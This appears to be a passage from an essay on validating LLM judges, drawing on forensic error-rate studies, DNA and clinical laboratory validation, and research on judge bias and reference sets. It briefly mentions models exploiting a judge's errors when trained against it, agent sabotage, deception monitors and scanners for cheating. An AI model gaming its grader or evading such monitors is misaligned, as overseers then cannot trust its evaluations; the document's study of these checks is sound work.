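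Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, note that studies almost always treat inconclusive answers as correct in effect. An examiner can therefore lower the measured error rate by calling every hard comparison inconclusive. PCAST gives the extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results and 10 false positives in 1,000 tests. Its error rate is 1% of all tests but 100% of the definite answers. PCAST prefers the second figure because prosecutors generally rely on definite answers.

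*How to make better forensic decisions* explains that an examiner who may answer "inconclusive" has two thresholds, one for identification and one for exclusion, and leaves everything between them unclassified. Widening the gap between the thresholds makes the remaining answers more accurate without making the examiner better at telling guns apart.

The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich proposed counting an inconclusive answer as an error when a panel of experts or the majority of participants judged the evidence good enough for a definite one. This would be fairer than counting every inconclusive answer as an error, but it depends on the panel or majority being right. Monson and colleagues cite a palm-print study in which 45 identifications went against a consensus for exclusion, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

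Publishing the whole table of results would be better than publishing only an error rate, as *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) recommends. The paper compares a method that always answers "inconclusive" with one that is always right. Both have error rates of 0%, and only the full table shows that the first is useless. The paper also distinguishes a method's performance from an examiner's conformance to it. Whether an examiner should have called a particular bullet inconclusive is a question about conformance and does not affect how well the method separates same-gun from different-gun pairs.

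The full table also shows how strong each answer is as evidence. In the FBI study, examiners reported an identification for 76.6% of same-gun bullet pairs and 0.7% of different-gun pairs, so an identification was about 109 times as likely when the gun was the same. At these rates, about 99% of identifications would be right if half the pairs in casework came from the same gun, and about 92% would be right if a tenth did.

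Examiners gave inconclusive answers about three times as often when the guns were different (65.5% against 20.5%), so a jury that hears "inconclusive" should treat it as slight evidence that the guns were different. Guyll and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, found the same tendency among 228 examiners. They concluded that the method is valid and that definite answers are rarely wrong, but that inconclusive answers greatly reduce its sensitivity and specificity.

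Examiners may answer "inconclusive" less often in casework than in studies. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* (Scurich, Garrett and Thompson, 2022) asked 79 examiners about their work, and the median examiner reported inconclusive results in 20% of cases. In the FBI study, the figure for bullets was 51%. Examiners may be more cautious when they know they are being tested, or the FBI's bullets may have been harder to compare. Caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in *Blind testing in firearms*, Houston examiners who did not know they were being tested still answered "inconclusive" in 74% of different-gun comparisons.

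### Are the firearms studies good enough?

Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, reviewed 28 studies and concluded that none can establish the validity of firearm comparison. No research team had calculated in advance how many examiners, guns and bullets it needed, or shown that its sample represented real casework. Nearly all the teams treated inconclusive answers in ways that could understate the error rate, and most handled missing responses badly. Any confidence intervals they reported did not properly account for the same examiners and guns appearing in many comparisons.

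Several of these criticisms apply to the FBI study. Only 173 of the 256 examiners who expressed interest took part, and they may have been more careful than average. The bullets came from just 38 guns, and the study's confidence interval for false identifications of bullets, from 0.3% to 1.4%, accounts for differences between examiners but not between guns. Monson and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. They chose unusually difficult guns and ammunition, so the error rates may be higher than in ordinary work.

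A study with some of these flaws can be useful for more than planning a better one, as Chin, Growns and colleagues argue in *Towards cumulative forensic science*. Two studies with different guns and different volunteers both found false identifications in about 1% of different-gun comparisons, so it would be surprising if the true figure under similar conditions were 20%. But a court cannot learn from either study the error rate of a particular laboratory, or of examiners who would never volunteer for a test.

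The disagreement arises partly because PCAST treats foundational validity as something a method either has or lacks. Under its criteria, two good studies were enough for fingerprints, but one was too few for firearms. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* treats validity as a matter of degree, which is probably closer to how evidence accumulates, though a trial judge still has to admit or exclude the testimony.

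### Developmental and internal validation of DNA methods

DNA laboratories have the clearest duty to validate their methods before using them. To take part in the national DNA database, a laboratory must follow the FBI's Quality Assurance Standards, which require two kinds of validation. Developmental validation establishes when a new method works and when it fails, and the method's developer usually does most of it. For internal validation, each laboratory tests samples with known contents to show that the method performs as expected with its own staff and equipment. This resembles the division between a manufacturer's study and a laboratory's verification under CLIA.

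Internal validation matters most for complex mixtures, such as a swab from a door handle that several people have touched. The profiles overlap, some of the DNA may be missing, and the analyst may not know how many people contributed. PCAST found that analysts' subjective interpretation of these mixtures was not valid. Many laboratories now use probabilistic genotyping software, which calculates how much more probable the DNA results would be if the suspect had contributed than if an unknown person had. These calculations depend on the strength and variability of the signals from a laboratory's instruments, so a program that works well in one laboratory can give misleading results in another that hasn't set it up properly.

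In 2016 PCAST considered the software valid only for the range that the evidence covered, which was mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, develops this idea in its review of DNA mixture interpretation, IR 8351, using the term "factor space" for the range of conditions that affect how hard a mixture is to interpret. These include the number of contributors, the amount of DNA from each, how far it has degraded and how much the contributors' profiles overlap. A laboratory should be able to show that its validation samples cover the part of the factor space that a case falls in.

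Testing a method across the range of conditions found in casework takes many samples. Four factors at four levels each give 256 combinations, so a laboratory that tests 60 different mixtures leaves at least three-quarters of them untested. It doesn't need to test every combination if performance changes smoothly between them, but good results on two-person mixtures are weak evidence of how the method will perform on a degraded sample from five people. In the 2021 draft of its review, NIST found too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliably laboratories interpret mixtures.

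In *People v. Hillary* (2016), a New York murder case, prosecutors accused Oral Nicholas Hillary, who was later acquitted, of killing a 12-year-old boy. They wanted to present results from STRmix, a widely used probabilistic genotyping program that one of its developers had run on data from the New York State Police laboratory. The judge excluded the results because that laboratory had not internally validated the program. The ruling did not require proof that STRmix was a bad program or that its answer in this case was wrong.

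### An uneven duty

Few other forensic methods have faced anything like these requirements. PCAST's verdicts in 2016 ranged from strong support to almost none:

| Method | PCAST's finding in 2016 |
|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Valid |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Software valid within limits; subjective interpretation not valid |
| Fingerprints | Valid, with a substantial false-positive rate |
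| Firearms | Short of valid, with one well-designed study |
| Bite marks | Far from valid, with false-positive rates typically above 10% |
| Matching a print to a particular shoe | No appropriate studies |
| Hair under a microscope | Validity not established by the studies the Justice Department cited |

Courts had nonetheless admitted all these kinds of evidence, in some cases for decades. The FBI used DNA to recheck 80 hair comparisons in which its examiners had found the hairs indistinguishable, and in 9 of them (11%) the hairs came from different people.

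Rule 702 has become somewhat stricter since PCAST wrote, through a December 2023 amendment making explicit that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The rule still sets no minimum accuracy and does not require a black-box study. Some states use the older *Frye* test, which requires that the relevant scientific community generally accept a method. A method can pass that test even if its practitioners have never measured how often it is wrong.

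Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, but a machine's output can reach a court without an expert to explain it. Proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to Rule 702's reliability standards, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal courts' rule-makers published it for comment in August 2025, and on the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

England and Wales have gone further and put the duty on the provider of the forensic work. The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code, in force since October 2023, requires providers to show that their methods are valid and to keep technical records that would let another competent practitioner reproduce the work (Singh and Devi, 2026, *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*). A court may take a breach into account, but a breach does not automatically make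 the evidence inadmissible.

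## The case for holding LLM judges to the same requirement

Medical laboratories and DNA laboratories that take part in the national database must test a method on samples with known answers before they report its results. Under a similar rule for LLM judges, developers would not rely on a judge's verdicts for a particular purpose until the judge had met an acceptance criterion for that purpose on a reference set. The case for this rule rests on five premises, all of which are fairly safe for a blood test but open to doubt for an LLM judge.

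### The argument

1. *A judge's verdict is a classification with a right answer that does not depend on the judge.* A blood sample either contains antibodies to a virus or it doesn't, whatever the test shows. Some verdicts are like this, such as whether the answer to an arithmetic problem is correct. But a judge may also have to decide whether a reply is empathetic or harmful, and careful people can disagree about that without either of them being wrong.

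2. *Developers can assemble enough cases with known answers.* A laboratory can collect samples that a better method has already classified. For a judge, the better method is often a panel of experts, who are slow and expensive and don't always agree. Some of the failures that matter most, such as sabotage by an AI agent, are also so rare that there are few real examples to collect.

3. *A criterion fixed in advance separates the judges that are fit for the use from the rest.* Doctors know roughly what follows from a missed infection or a false alarm, so they can say which error rates are tolerable. Developers often can't say what a wrong verdict costs, particularly when they use the same judge to rank models and to reward them in training, and a pass mark may then be arbitrary.

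4. *Performance on the reference set predicts performance on the cases to be judged.* The chemistry of blood changes little from year to year, and a manufacturer can study the kind of patient who will later take the test. A judge has to assess text from new models, which may make different mistakes from the models in the reference set. If developers train a model against the judge, it may even learn to exploit the judge's errors.

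5. *Using an untested judge costs more than waiting.* A wrong blood result can lead to harmful treatment, and a laboratory can usually send samples elsewhere while it validates its own test. A developer who switches off an untested monitor may have nothing to put in its place.

The argument allows for imperfect judges. A judge that raises many false alarms could pass as a first screen if people read everything it flags. Whether the premises hold also depends on the use. Marking arithmetic probably satisfies all five, while rating empathy may fail the first because there is no single right answer.

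The consequence depends on which premise fails. If a developer cannot reasonably wait to validate the judge, they still have good reason to measure it, but can use it in the meantime. If many items have no single right answer, it is unclear what an error rate would mean. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, note that evaluators usually collect several human ratings of each item and merge them into one "gold" label. Merging gives each item one answer even when the instructions support more than one.

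### Judges in healthcare research

Two reviews from 2026 suggest that many medical researchers don't take particular care with LLM judges, even though they already know how to validate a diagnostic test.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies. In 13 of them, no human experts checked the judge. The other 36 involved a median of three experts. In some studies the experts labelled a reference set, while in others they only looked over a sample of the judge's verdicts afterwards.

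Thirty-six of the 49 studies (a different 36) reported no test for bias. Three studies tested whether the order of the answers affected the verdict, one tested the effect of length, and none checked whether a judge's scores stayed stable over time. About 40% did not report their prompts, which makes it very hard for others to verify the judge.

Researchers could validate a judge carefully against physicians without running bias tests such as swapping the order of two answers. However, 27 of the 49 studies used only GPT models as judges, and a GPT judge may share gaps in medical knowledge with the GPT model it is grading. Bias tests would not expose an error that both models make. Comparing the judge with experts might, so the 13 studies without any experts are probably a bigger worry than the missing bias tests. Only one of the 49 systems had reached production, so few of these verdicts could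 have affected patients.

The other review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, covers 134 studies, of which 7 appeared in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. Of the 134, 132 worked on the judge's prompt, but only 8 used procedures to reduce predictable biases or stabilise the scores, such as showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Researchers who compared judges with experts often found moderate to strong agreement, though it varied widely between tasks. The two reviews searched much of the same literature, so they are not independent evidence.

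Li and colleagues report that LLM judges' agreement with experts was between 0.82 and 0.93 for structured documentation and between 0.47 and 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges mix several statistics, so only the broad pattern is informative. On complex reasoning, clinicians also disagreed with one another. In MedHELM, a set of medical benchmarks, the correlation was 0.47 between a jury of LLMs and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves.

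Comparing a judge with human labels can also be less informative when the judge and the humans were given different tasks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni et al.) describes three papers that tested judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings. The original annotators rated the fluency of five summaries side by side, on a scale from 1 to 5. The judges in the three papers rated summaries one at a time or in pairs, often on other scales, and one paper gave its judge no definition of fluency. A low correlation with the human ratings could therefore mean that the judge was bad or that its task differed from the annotators' task.

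Li and colleagues propose a remedy, MedJUDGE, whose requirements become stricter as the risk to patients rises. At every level of risk, a judge's scores must vary by less than 5% when the order of the answers or the scoring scale changes, and must correlate only weakly with answer length. A judge that fails any of these tests should not be used. Li and colleagues describe the limits as starting points that still need testing on clinical tasks. A judge could meet all the limits and still be wrong about the medicine, so MedJUDGE also requires validation by experts.

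### An LLM judge as an "index test"

In the clinical study *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) calls the LLM judge an "index test", the term in diagnostic testing for the test whose accuracy is under study. Three physicians supplied the reference standard without knowing which model and prompt had produced each response or what the judge had decided.

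Four models each answered 300 clinical questions twice, once with a standard prompt and once with a cautious prompt that told them to list the missing evidence and avoid firm conclusions when they lacked information. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, checked the answers for "unsafe overconfidence", such as a definite diagnosis based on too little evidence. It flagged 49.3% of answers to the standard prompt and 24.7% of answers to the cautious one.

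A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same answers with the same instructions, and its scores showed a reduction of only 13.1 percentage points, about half as large. The judges agreed on 67% of all the responses they both scored, with a kappa of 0.19. In nearly all the disagreements, GPT-5.4-nano labeled the response unsafe and Sonnet labeled it safe. This happened 1,147 times, and the reverse happened 15 times.

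The physicians' verdicts were much closer to Sonnet's than to GPT-5.4-nano's. They agreed with Sonnet on all 46 responses that only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged as unsafe. In a balanced sample of 120 responses, they judged 6.7% unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano flagged 44%.

That sample contained too few unsafe responses to estimate sensitivity, so Afrasyab assembled another 72 responses, using prompts and incomplete cases likely to produce unsafe answers. Afrasyab chose them without looking at the judge's labels. The physicians could assess 66 of the responses and considered 6 unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all 6, for a sensitivity of 1.00, but it also flagged almost half of the safe ones, for a specificity of 0.55. With only 6 unsafe cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 0.61 to 1.00.

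Even these figures don't hold for the whole experiment. A judge with a specificity of 0.55 and a high sensitivity would flag at least 45% of any set of answers, even if every answer were safe. GPT-5.4-nano flagged only 24.7% of the answers to the cautious prompt, so its specificity on those answers must have been about 0.75 or higher. Since the physicians found few unsafe answers overall, much of the measured improvement probably came from fewer false alarms. The cautious prompt did help according to both judges, and Afrasyab recommends relying on the direction of such results rather than their size.

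The reference standard needed checking too. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings of a set of 90 responses because that physician had called 87.8% of them unsafe (against 5.8% in another set) and had given nearly identical reasons for most of them. The study also used another LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, to measure how much the cautious prompt reduced accuracy. Based on that judge's verdicts, which no physician checked, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% on questions that had enough information to answer.

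Afrasyab is the study's only author and founded the company that paid for it. The physicians also reviewed the judge after it had scored the main experiment, so their findings changed the interpretation of the results rather than the choice of judge. A medical laboratory would have to review a method before using it.

### How benchmark developers check their graders

Some benchmark developers have measured their graders against people and published the results. OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, involved 262 physicians. Li and colleagues report the agreement between its grader and the physicians as a macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for positive and negative verdicts. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number.) Random guessing would score at most 0.5. The grader scored between 0.572 and 0.706, while physicians compared with one another scored between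 0.569 and 0.730.

The HealthBench grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. This is a reasonable argument for using it in place of a single physician, but weaker evidence that its verdicts are correct, because the physicians disagreed so often.

OpenAI's PaperBench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. An LLM judge marks each attempt against a long list of specific requirements. To test the judge, OpenAI built a separate reference set called JudgeEval from attempts that people had graded, and the judge it chose reached an F1 of 0.83. A judge with that score can still mark many individual requirements wrong. Averaging over a long list will cancel some of the errors, but not a general tendency to be lenient or strict, and you can't tell from the F1 score alone whether the judge has one.

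The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an example in which expert review exposed serious problems. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes how the institute asked models from 2024 for detailed laboratory plans, including one for genetically engineering petunias. An LLM judge scored each plan ten times from 0 to 10 against criteria written by experts, and the institute used the median. A score of 5 or more meant the plan was feasible.

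The judge rated 86% of the petunia plans by OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible. When experts checked a small sample of plans that the judge had rated feasible, they lowered the scores of more than 70%. A common reason was that a plan didn't name the specific piece of DNA needed to carry the new gene, as the criteria required. The judge had been too lenient about this. Grading each plan ten times and taking the median could not have fixed the problem, because the median of lenient scores is also lenient.

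Pencharz and colleagues suggest two responses. If the experts consider the name essential, the institute can make the instructions stricter. If they don't, it can drop the requirement, which would turn some of the judge's errors into correct verdicts. This is sensible while the criteria are still in development, but it shows that the "right answer" can change after the judge has given its verdict.

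The institute had two experts grade five plans per task, chosen at random from those the judge had rated feasible. This can reveal false positives but not false negatives, because a good plan that used a method missing from the criteria would get a low score and never reach the experts. The judge's scores correlated strongly with the experts' only after several rounds of changes to the criteria and the prompt, and little of that work carried over to new tasks.

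Developers disclose some of the same information in system cards, but unevenly. OpenAI gave both precision and recall for its deception monitor, but its test of the GPT-5.5 monitor on borderline transcripts can't show how often that monitor raises false alarms. A fair estimate of its biological-threat grader's accuracy would require answers that weren't used to adjust the grader. Anthropic explained what its judge of reasoning about grading had to count, but readers would also need the judge's error rates on labelled transcripts to know how far to trust the reported rate.

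### A proposed standard for documentation

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard set of 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge. Its five cards cover the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial phase, the final model and prompt, and the evaluation of the judge itself. The format follows earlier proposals for documenting datasets and AI models.

Several of the questions correspond to duties that CLIA places on medical laboratories. Users should explain how they built the test set, whether it included hard cases, and whether they tested the judge for validity and reliability. If they plan to keep using the judge, they should also say how they will maintain it. The cards recommend a trial phase on a small set that combines a random sample with difficult cases, so that users find problems before they run a full evaluation.

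The cards also address the common shortcut of treating a judge as valid because an earlier study tested it, even when the researcher's own task is different. CLIA does not allow laboratories to rely on earlier testing alone, even for a test that the FDA has cleared.

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues don't set a pass mark, because they argue that "good enough" depends on the task. They say moderate agreement may be acceptable if it matches the state of the art or suits the intended use. Matching the state of the art seems a poor reason by itself to accept a judge, since the best one available may still be too inaccurate for the decision at hand. A user could also complete all five cards honestly, report that the judge performed badly, and use it anyway, though readers could at least see this from the cards.

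### Official guidance and law

Official guidance now recommends validating LLM judges, but there is no general legal duty comparable to CLIA's. The clearest recommendation comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) says evaluators should validate a judge's output against human judgements on a representative sample, and calls this one of the most important procedural differences between human and automated grading.

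The guidance also recommends checking the grader for bias, keeping full logs of its verdicts and considering several judges. Evaluators should use separate data for adjusting any part of their procedure and for producing the final results. This seems to rule out reporting a judge's accuracy on the transcripts a developer used to improve its prompt.

The network wrote these recommendations for outside evaluators who run existing tests of what models can do. They formally exclude tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards and measurements of how a model tends to behave, although developers use judges for all three. The guidance does cover LLM scanners that search transcripts for cheating, and recommends comparing their output with human labels too. It sets no minimum sample size or accuracy for a judge.

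The network built on work by NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft of AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary, and gives March 31 as the deadline for comments. The network's document still linked to the initial draft in July. According to NIST (2026), the network's members had reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

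AISI's work on laboratory plans describes the institute's own method and does not require anything of anyone else. The network's guidance refers readers to that work for advice on writing grading criteria.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a requirement. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Companies that sign accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods to assess and reduce that risk. The network notes that an appendix to the chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A company could hardly show that an evaluation was internally valid if nobody had checked the judge that scored it, so the code arguably indirectly requires some validation of judges.

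However, signing the code is optional. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission is due to begin enforcing them a year later.

Li and colleagues point out that an LLM judge whose verdicts inform triage or prescribing could count as medical-device software, depending on its intended use and how independently it operates. The FDA could then require evidence of its performance. The same model with the same prompt would not need that evidence to score a research benchmark.

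## Where the known answers in a judge's reference set come from

Before validating a judge, developers must settle the correct verdict for every item in the reference set. The first two premises of the argument for validation are that correct verdicts exist and that developers can collect enough of them. How well those premises hold depends on where the verdicts come from. There are four main sources: someone builds an item to have a particular answer, experts agree on the answer, later events settle it, or the item is labeled according to how it was produced.

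### Four sources of known answers

The simplest way to get a known answer is to build the item around it. A developer can set an arithmetic question that a program can check, or take a correct proof and plant an error in it. The forensic studies also built their items this way, so the researchers knew which gun had fired each bullet.

Editing a text to plant an error doesn't always produce the intended error. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, took scientific claims that stayed within their evidence and had a language model exaggerate them, for example by extending a result to a wider population or deleting a "may". Three people compared each original with its rewrite, without knowing which was which. At least two of the three saw the intended change in 246 of 288 cases, so about 15% of the labels would have been wrong if nobody had checked. The least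 reliable type of edit, which turned a single observation into a general fact, succeeded in 26 of 45 cases.

Edits meant to preserve meaning also failed. When the model padded sentences, it added phrases that make a new claim, such as "as is well known". The annotators saw a change of meaning in 67% of a first batch of 46 padded items. Rewriting the model's instructions three times did not solve the problem, but a program that rejected phrases on a fixed list cut the figure to 11%.

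Expert consensus is the usual source of known answers when no program can check them, as with the safety of medical advice. It typically fails when experts share a mistake or when a majority vote hides a real disagreement. In the palm-print study mentioned earlier, when an examiner made an identification that contradicted the consensus, the consensus was usually wrong.

Some known answers come from later outcomes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) cites earlier work that measured judgement about research ideas by citations, publication or experimental results. Outcomes can measure the wrong thing. Citations, for example, depend on fashion as well as quality. Outcomes also exist only for ideas that somebody pursued, so the reference set will contain few of the ideas a good judge would have rejected. Many outcomes are known only after the judge is needed.

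The easiest way to label outputs is by how they were produced, without reading them. For example, a developer might instruct one model to answer honestly and another to deceive, then label everything from the second model "deceptive". Some of those answers may be honest. Even if every label is right, the deceptive answers may be longer or more formal than the honest ones, and a judge could use those differences to separate the two groups without detecting any deception. Deliberately planted errors have the same problems unless someone confirms that each is a real error and that planting it left no other trace a judge could use.

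### Predicting labels from surface features

Chen and colleagues looked for such traces in five public datasets that researchers use to validate judges. They trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters. These predictors could not assess whether an answer was correct or useful. Four of the datasets contain pairs of answers with one marked as better, so random guessing would be right half the time.

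| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs predicted correctly from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Each answer's assigned role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Each answer's assigned role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Each answer's assigned role in the pair | 54.7% |
| Comparison set | Entirely inherited from how the items were produced | 99.6% |

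The fifth public dataset, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time and has no comparable figure.

A judge could match 55% to 67% of the labels on these four datasets without judging the content. It could match nearly all the labels on the comparison set the same way, so a high score there would not be evidence that it can judge content.

Real judges probably gain less from surface features than the table suggests. The predictors learned from each dataset's own labels, which an ordinary judge has not seen unless the dataset was in its training data. Chen and colleagues also tested predictors trained on one dataset on another. This was possible for only two combinations, and in both the predictor did much worse than on the dataset it had learned from, so much of what it had learned must have been specific to that dataset.

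RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove a surface clue. Judges tend to favour long answers, so its developers limited the length of the better answer in each pair. As a result, the better answer is shorter in 59.7% of pairs, and a judge that prefers short answers will beat chance. RM-Bench handles the problem better because its developers wrote each answer in three styles and compared them in every combination, which leaves style with little connection to the label.

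The MT-Bench result is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues expected human votes to be less predictable than inherited labels, but found the reverse. People may prefer longer answers, in which case length is part of the preference that the votes measure. That would be a serious flaw in a reference set for a judge used to identify correct answers, but fine for one used to predict which answers people will like.

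Chen and colleagues recommend reporting what they call validation power:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − surface predictor's agreement with the labels

Both figures are corrected for chance. If the difference is close to zero, you learn almost nothing from a judge's agreement with the labels, however high it is. The calculation needs only the dataset, a simple predictor, and an estimate of how well people do. The result is only an upper limit, because a better surface predictor might recover more of the labels.

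The public datasets seemed to have much less of a leak problem when Chen and colleagues gave their predictors one answer at a time instead of a pair. In RewardBench, good answers have no particular length, but the shorter answer in a pair is more often the better one. Anyone who uses a judge to compare pairs should therefore test for leaks with pairs.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

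When the instructions allow more than one answer, even a careful rater may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for the same item. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. It can arise because the rater lacks context, such as who is talking to whom, or because the criterion is vague, as "toxic" is when nobody has said whether mild sarcasm counts. It is different from a disagreement between two raters who are each sure of their answer.

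Most rating tasks force people to choose one label, which hides whether they thought the other label was also reasonable. Suppose 45% of raters consider a comment clearly toxic, 20% consider it clearly not toxic, and 35% think either label is reasonable. If the undecided raters toss a coin, 62.5% of all raters will choose "toxic", and that will become the official label. Now suppose a judge's assessments split in the same proportions over repeated runs, but it always answers "not toxic" when it rates either label as reasonable. It will answer "toxic" only 45% of the time, so its most common verdict will be "not toxic". The validation study will count this as an error, even though the judge and the raters differ only in how they choose when either label is reasonable.

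When raters must pick one label, a 50–50 split could mean that half are sure of one answer and half are sure of the other, or that all of them find both answers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that unless raters have instructions for what to do when several labels fit, infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion could produce the same choices.

Their solution is to ask each rater for a response set, meaning every label that the rater considers reasonable. For the comment above, 80% of raters would include "toxic" (45% + 35%) and 55% would include "not toxic" (20% + 35%). The judge provides response sets too, and its error on an item is

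(J₁ − H₁)² + (J₂ − H₂)²

where J₁ and H₁ are the shares of the judge's and the humans' response sets that include the first label, and J₂ and H₂ are the shares that include the second. Averaging over all items gives the judge's score, and lower is better. The judge in the example would have an error of zero.

Whoever uses the judge can then decide how to handle doubtful cases. A children's website might remove any comment that at least half the raters could reasonably call toxic, while a news site might want a much higher threshold. If raters are forced to choose one label, each rater has already made that decision in their own way.

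Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with nine commercial language models as judges. They used different measures of agreement to pick the best judge, then checked how well the chosen judge filtered content or estimated how common a property was. Judges picked by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than judges picked using response sets.

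In an earlier version of the experiment, Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models on toxicity. The standard method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best of the eight, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones.

These figures depend on an assumption about which other labels the human raters would have accepted, because the datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values, based on the judges' behaviour, for the probability that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. At values below about 0.2 to 0.3, one standard measure, which compares the whole spread of forced choices rather than the majority label, did almost as well as theirs. On some tasks the standard method still picked the right judge. The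 31% is also the worst case, not the average. Relying on forced choices can clearly lead to choosing the wrong judge, but how often this happens in practice is uncertain.

Developers can often reduce the problem with little work. They can add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. If they already have forced-choice ratings, collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for about 100 items recovers most of the benefit in Guerdan and colleagues' experiments. Response sets take raters more effort, however, and the method doesn't work for continuous scores.

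"Both verdicts are reasonable" can itself be an item's known answer, so indeterminacy weakens the first premise less than it might seem to. But sensitivity and specificity require every item to be either positive or negative. A developer who reports these measures must either decide in advance how to count items with two reasonable verdicts or report those items separately.

### How many raters an item needs

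Adding raters helps in different ways depending on why they disagree. Suppose an item has a right answer and each rater independently finds it 80% of the time. A majority of three raters will be right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%, so there is little reason to pay for many more.

Suppose 60% of all qualified people would call an item harmful. A majority vote will return the minority view about 32% of the time with a panel of five, and about 15% of the time with a panel of 25. With small panels, many labels on items like this would change if the developer hired different raters. Adding raters helps mainly by giving a better estimate of the 60–40 split, but a majority label doesn't record that split.

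A fixed budget forces a choice between more items and more raters per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita et al., 2026) examined this choice using datasets with many ratings per item. It found that 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough to compare two models reliably on at least one measure, but the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. Measures that use the full spread of responses gained the most from extra raters. The study compared models rather than validating judges, but a judge's reference set involves the same trade-off. Many reference sets have far fewer raters. Among the healthcare studies in Li and colleagues' review that used experts, the median number of experts was three.

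### TASTE and the judgement of research proposals

AI developers would like models to help with safety research, including deciding which projects are worth doing. Nobody can look up which projects those are, and few people are qualified to give an opinion. The AI Safety Taste Evaluation (TASTE) is an attempt to build a reference set for these decisions. It contains 92 pairs of research proposals, and a model has to say which one in each pair an experienced researcher preferred.

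Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's research fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have led to these proposals, added some questions of their own, and kept 45. Claude then wrote three new proposals for each question, making 135 in total.

Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not joined that researcher's discussion.

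| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Agreement with the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% | 370 |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% | 76 |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% | 353 |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 65 |
| After discussion, strong confidence, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% | 19 |

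Working alone, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68%, which Baig and colleagues credit to discussion combined with filtering for confidence. Discussion by itself did not raise agreement. It may have helped the confident researchers, whose agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 65 comparisons, the 68% could easily be off by 10 points.

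The 53% and the 68% also describe different sets of comparisons. The 68% excludes the comparisons the researchers were unsure about, which were more than four-fifths of the total. Excluding them probably accounts for most of the 15-point gain.

Nineteen comparisons are too few for a benchmark, so Baig and colleagues also paired proposals written for different questions. Among the confident preferences in these pairs, requiring a gap of at least two points in the overall score raised agreement from 64% to 79%. One proposal appeared in 40 of the remaining 166 pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which produced the final 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. This estimate combines scores from different people because, for many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where another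 researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

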